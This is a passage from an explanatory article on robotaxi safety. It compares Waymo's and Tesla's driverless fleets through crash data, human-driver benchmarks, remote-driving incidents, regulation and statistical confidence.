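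Waymo accepts much of this. It has replaced many specialized programs with fewer, larger models, and it trains its main model end to end, so a bad driving decision also leads to corrections in the parts that interpret the sensors. But it rejects a "pure" end-to-end network, which has nothing in the middle that engineers or other software can inspect. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company's model also produces an explicit description of the objects and road layout around the car. A separate onboard validation layer checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

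As a simplified example of such a check, suppose a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead. The car needs about 16 metres to stop from 54 kilometres an hour and about 23 metres from 65. The checker could therefore allow a path that approaches at the lower speed and reject one at the higher speed, without using any information about why the network proposed them.

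Waymo uses the extra layer because even the largest models sometimes make things up. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that a person can reload a chatbot's bad answer, but a car's mistake can't be undone. He also said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety requirements at its scale. He gave no figures, and Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators adopted the standards it already meets.

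The checker also has a weakness, because it gets some of its information from Waymo's main model. If the model misses a pedestrian, the checker may not catch the mistake, so it protects better against bad decisions than against bad perception. Still, the checker's rules stay the same when Waymo retrains the network. Lambert observes that FSD updates often improve some things and make others worse, a common problem when retraining changes a whole network at once.

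### Human help from a distance

A car with an empty driver's seat may still get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, an employee provides information the car requests or suggests a route, but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the employee steers, brakes and accelerates. Favarò and colleagues stated in 2023 that Waymo used only remote assistance. Tesla uses both remote assistance and remote driving.

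In the federal reports, Munchen found five crashes that happened while a remote employee was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took control. Tesla nevertheless reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two it mentioned the remote driver only in the written description. Munchen found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

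Five crashes are too few to show how risky remote driving is, especially since nobody outside Tesla knows how often its staff do it. The comparison with Waymo is also less meaningful because a company that doesn't drive its cars remotely can't crash them that way. Bad advice from a remote assistant could also contribute to a crash, but Munchen's count would not include that crash. Remote driving does add the hazard of delay, however. If the video and commands take a fifth of a second in total, a car moving at 10 miles an hour travels about 90 centimetres before it responds.

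Remote driving shows that some of Tesla's cars can't recover on their own when they get stuck. That doesn't by itself disqualify them from Level 4, as Munchen acknowledges. A Level 4 car must reach a safe stop without human help, but a human may move it afterwards. Getting stuck will matter more when customers own Cybercabs, because Musk said the software that would let an owner recover a stuck car is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics.

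### What the law requires

Federal law leaves much of this process to the companies. US manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but not how well software drives. In 2021 Waymo proposed that companies also certify a safety case, as a first step towards regulating automated driving.

The Cybercab has made self-certification contentious because it lacks the usual manual controls and mirrors. Tesla certified that the car meets all the standards that apply to it. On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards do not apply to the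 car. A manufacturer can instead ask for an exemption, as Zoox did. The headline of Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) goes further than the audit, which has not reached a finding. The audit has not stopped Tesla from expanding the service.

States decide which companies may run cars without a driver. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and opening to the public, and a second agency must approve paid rides. Waymo and Zoox can sell driverless rides there, but Tesla could not as of late November, according to Munchen.

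Texas, one of the more permissive states, has recently tightened its rules. Companies now need state authorization and a plan for dealing with emergency services, after robotaxis got in the way of first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Both Waymo and Tesla were still carrying passengers there without drivers in the autumn.

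## What the crash records show

Waymo has published enough data to compare its cars with human drivers in detail. Tesla has released its first robotaxi safety figures, but even by its most generous count, its robotaxis have driven only about 3% as far as Waymo's.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, its benchmark is 5, not the simple average of 4.

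Waymo's crash counts in the comparison come from the reports it must file under the Standing General Order. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because police data leave them out too. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

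Waymo's researchers used this method in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. By March 2026, after more than 220 million miles, Waymo put the reduction at 94% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% for crashes with any injury. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that the 94% reduction meant 45 fewer serious crashes, although Waymo announced 47.

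The latest results cover 271.3 million miles through the end of June 2026. The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
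| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The 95% reduction rests on only three serious crashes, which critics say is too few to draw firm conclusions. With so few crashes, the long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be 85% below the benchmark. The reduction is therefore large, though its exact size is uncertain. The data combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't show how much Waymo reduces deaths.

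### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo produced these results itself, but it identifies the federal reports it used so that others can repeat the work. An independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also supports them. In it, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which drove about 50 million miles in that time.

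Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

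Waymo's results also depend on its benchmark, the average driver, which would be too easy a standard for a taxi service if professional drivers crash less often. If the benchmark crash rate were a third lower, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 73%. Removing the correction for unreported crashes as well would lower it to 61%. The average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a sober, attentive person.

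Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The human figures come from the same areas, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the results provide little evidence about rural roads, or about freeways, which the benchmark excludes.

### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded about 20 such violations, some after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Drivers have to stop for school buses because children may run into the road, but none of these violations would appear in the table above.

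In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact, and that by its own model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. Because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, a crash at 6 miles an hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. These figures are good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but they don't settle whether it should have been going 17 while children were arriving at school. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

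Waymo had another recall in June 2026, over cars that failed to recognize closed freeways, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Munchen, in Motorhead, counted 43 reported crashes of Tesla robotaxis from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars had roughly one reported crash every 83,000 miles, over nearly 2 million miles. The cars with monitors had one every 106,000 miles, based on the roughly 2 million paid miles they had driven by mid-2026. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

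Tesla's driverless crash rate per mile probably fell in August and September. Munchen describes a surge in crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet's mileage grew faster. Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles on 22 July. If the total had reached 500,000 by the end of that month, the fleet had one reported crash every 56,000 miles up to then and about one every 100,000 in August and September.

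Tesla's 22 October safety report lists no injuries or airbag deployments over 3.1 million miles. According to 刘, Tesla would expect human drivers to have nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over that distance, based on police data.

The federal reports include at least one driverless crash with an injury. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a Tesla robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas in September 2026 at about 29 miles an hour. One of its two riders later said they had sought medical care, and Tesla filed the crash as a minor injury with hospitalization. This is probably the driverless injury crash that Munchen counts.

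On the federal form, companies are supposed to report the worst injury anyone alleges, so a rider's claim is enough for an injury to count. Tesla may have left the crash out of its own report because it couldn't verify the injury, or because it didn't consider a pothole a collision, but neither explanation is confirmed.

Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 5 miles an hour. The two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, so a report limited to the driverless service would omit them.

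Even with the pothole injury included, Tesla's record is encouraging. If human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes, the chance of having one or none by luck is about 1 in 800. The chance of having no airbag crashes when four are expected is about 1 in 55. Unless Tesla's counts or the benchmarks are badly wrong, its driverless cars have had fewer of these crashes than average drivers would have had.

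A petition in September 2026 alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and included three videos. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The review covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The agency listed no crashes or injuries connected with the complaint.

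### Why common comparisons fail

Critics often say that Tesla's robotaxis crash several times as often as people do. The multiple depends heavily on which human figure they use. By early 2026 Tesla had reported a robotaxi crash about every 57,000 miles, all with monitors on board. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) gives three possible comparisons:

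| Human figure | Miles per crash | Tesla's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | About 9 times |
| Tesla's estimate, including minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 times |
| Estimate including unreported minor crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times |

All three compare city taxis to people driving on every kind of road. In the cities that IIHS studied, human drivers had a police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles, twice as often as the national figure in the table.

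Companies also have to report crashes so minor that few people would report them. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mile an hour. In both Tesla robotaxi crashes reported for mid-June to mid-July 2026, a human driver hit a stationary Tesla, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026).

Raw crash counts can be misleading. In October 2025, Electrek calculated that Waymo had one reported crash every 98,600 miles, which would make it about twice as dangerous as a person, based on the human figure of 200,000 miles per crash. But IIHS compared similar crashes in the same cities and found Waymo 68% safer than human drivers.

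At the IIHS rate for human drivers, 2 million miles would produce about eight police-reportable crashes. Tesla's driverless cars would match that rate if a third of their 24 reported crashes were police-reportable. In the IIHS sample the share was 22%, which would mean about five for Tesla. But that sample predates 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report some minor incidents, so Tesla's share could well be higher. On this measure, Tesla's cars could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than human drivers.

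### FSD's record with a human watching

In 2025 Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, called on self-driving companies to publish more safety data. Tesla then released a more detailed report on FSD, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. The report counts a crash even if the driver took over or FSD switched itself off shortly before impact. Because Tesla collects the data automatically from its cars, it gives no injury rates and uses airbag deployments as a substitute.

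Tesla compares FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves and with an estimated US average. It considers the first comparison stronger because the vehicles and the way it records crashes are the same. But drivers choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy traffic or bad weather, the manual miles will be more dangerous, and FSD will look safer than it is.

Tesla calculates the US average by dividing national mileage by an estimate of the number of vehicles involved in crashes where at least one car had to be towed. The national figures don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla assumes that crashes divide between them as they do for manually driven Teslas. Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions could raise or lower the average.

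FSD's crash record is hard to apply to robotaxis because they drive on a different mix of roads. Suppose a driver has one major crash per million city miles and one per 5 million highway miles. If 42% of the driver's miles were off the highway, as FSD's were in Tesla's October report, the driver would average 0.54 major crashes per million miles. The same driver would average 0.96 in a taxi that drove 95% of its miles on city streets.

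Munchen argues that FSD is getting less safe. Federal reports of Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments on non-highway roads rose 186% in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the increase probably comes from greater use and harder roads, since city driving now makes up more of FSD's miles than the 36% it did a year earlier.

FSD's crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Waymo's Phoenix study gave a figure for how much its drivers contributed, but nobody outside Tesla has one for FSD.

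### Redacted crash reports

Companies describe each crash in their federal reports but can ask NHTSA to withhold the description as confidential business information. Tesla did this for all its robotaxi crashes, and was the only robotaxi company to do so systematically, according to Futurism's *Room For Improvement*. Outsiders could count the crashes but not tell whether the Tesla had caused them. In December 2025 Tesla also changed its report of a July robotaxi crash from property damage only to a minor injury with hospitalization. NHTSA had already investigated the company for reporting crashes months late.

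More detail has since become public. Munchen could read how remote employees had crashed Tesla's robotaxis, and the Dallas report describes the pothole. But the public crash records for Tesla's driver assistance still lack details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes in which Tesla had told NHTSA that FSD or Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, was engaged. The system may not have caused them, and redactions make it harder for outsiders to find out.

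### The two fleets in Austin

Austin allows a more direct comparison, because both companies drive there and file the same federal reports. According to EVXL, Waymo had reported about 50 incidents in the city by early 2026, and Tesla had reported 14. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles there by the end of 2025, or about 214,000 for each incident. Tesla's figure was 57,000, so it reported crashes nearly four times as often per mile, even with safety monitors on board. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the dates don't match exactly and a scrape counts the same as a serious crash.

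There is less to compare on injuries from driverless crashes. Waymo had about 11 injury crashes in 21.1 million Austin miles to June 2026, compared with the 68 expected from its benchmark. None involved serious injuries, compared with an expected three or four that would. These newer results are far better than the 4% increase IIHS found for Waymo's first months in the city.

Tesla had one driverless injury crash in nearly 2 million miles across all its cities by the end of September, about the same rate as Waymo's in Austin. But with only one crash, Tesla's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. That ranges from far better than Waymo to only slightly better than Austin's human drivers, whose rate in Waymo's benchmark is 3.25.

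### How many miles are enough

Serious injuries are rarer still, so it takes much longer to measure them. In Waymo's data to December 2025, the benchmark for human drivers was 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles; it is now 0.21. At 0.22, human drivers would average 0.68 such crashes in 3.1 million miles. If crashes happen independently, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 51% chance (*e*^−0.68) of having none over that distance, so Tesla's first 3.1 million miles provide almost no evidence about serious crashes.

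To show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers, a fleet with no serious crashes must have driven far enough that a fleet with the human crash rate would have less than a 5% chance of the same record. That takes enough miles for human drivers to average three serious crashes, since the chance of having none is then *e*^−3, or about 5%. At the human rate of 0.22 serious crashes per million miles, the fleet would need about 14 million miles. If it had one serious crash, it would need about 22 million.

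Tesla may be close to having enough miles to show that its driverless cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If all 10 million miles it announced in December were driverless and no one was seriously injured, a fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have had an 11% chance of matching that record. At 840,000 miles a week, Tesla would reach 14 million miles about five weeks later, and if there were still no serious injuries, that chance would fall to about 5%.

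### What outside analysts conclude

Most outside experts who have examined Waymo's data consider its cars safer than human drivers. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's own June announcement that the results are more convincing because they are consistent across cities. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who spent weeks studying an earlier set of the data, was impressed by a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025).

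David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative was more sceptical. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The IIHS study, published five months later, largely answers that question for Waymo in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Analysts disagree about Tesla's record, partly over whether fault should count. BASENOR, which sells accessories to Tesla owners, takes a favourable view in *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* because Tesla was wholly or partly at fault in only 6 of its first 17 reported robotaxi crashes, all minor. Alvarez likewise emphasizes a month in which Tesla's robotaxis caused no crashes. Lambert and Munchen, who count every reported crash, conclude that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than human drivers.

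Knowing who was at fault in a crash helps in deciding what to fix, but if a car brakes without reason and is hit from behind, the other driver may get the blame. Waymo avoids this problem by counting every crash of a given severity. Outsiders would need to know how far Tesla's cars drive in each city to do the same for them. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, wants the reporting system improved before driverless cars become much more common.
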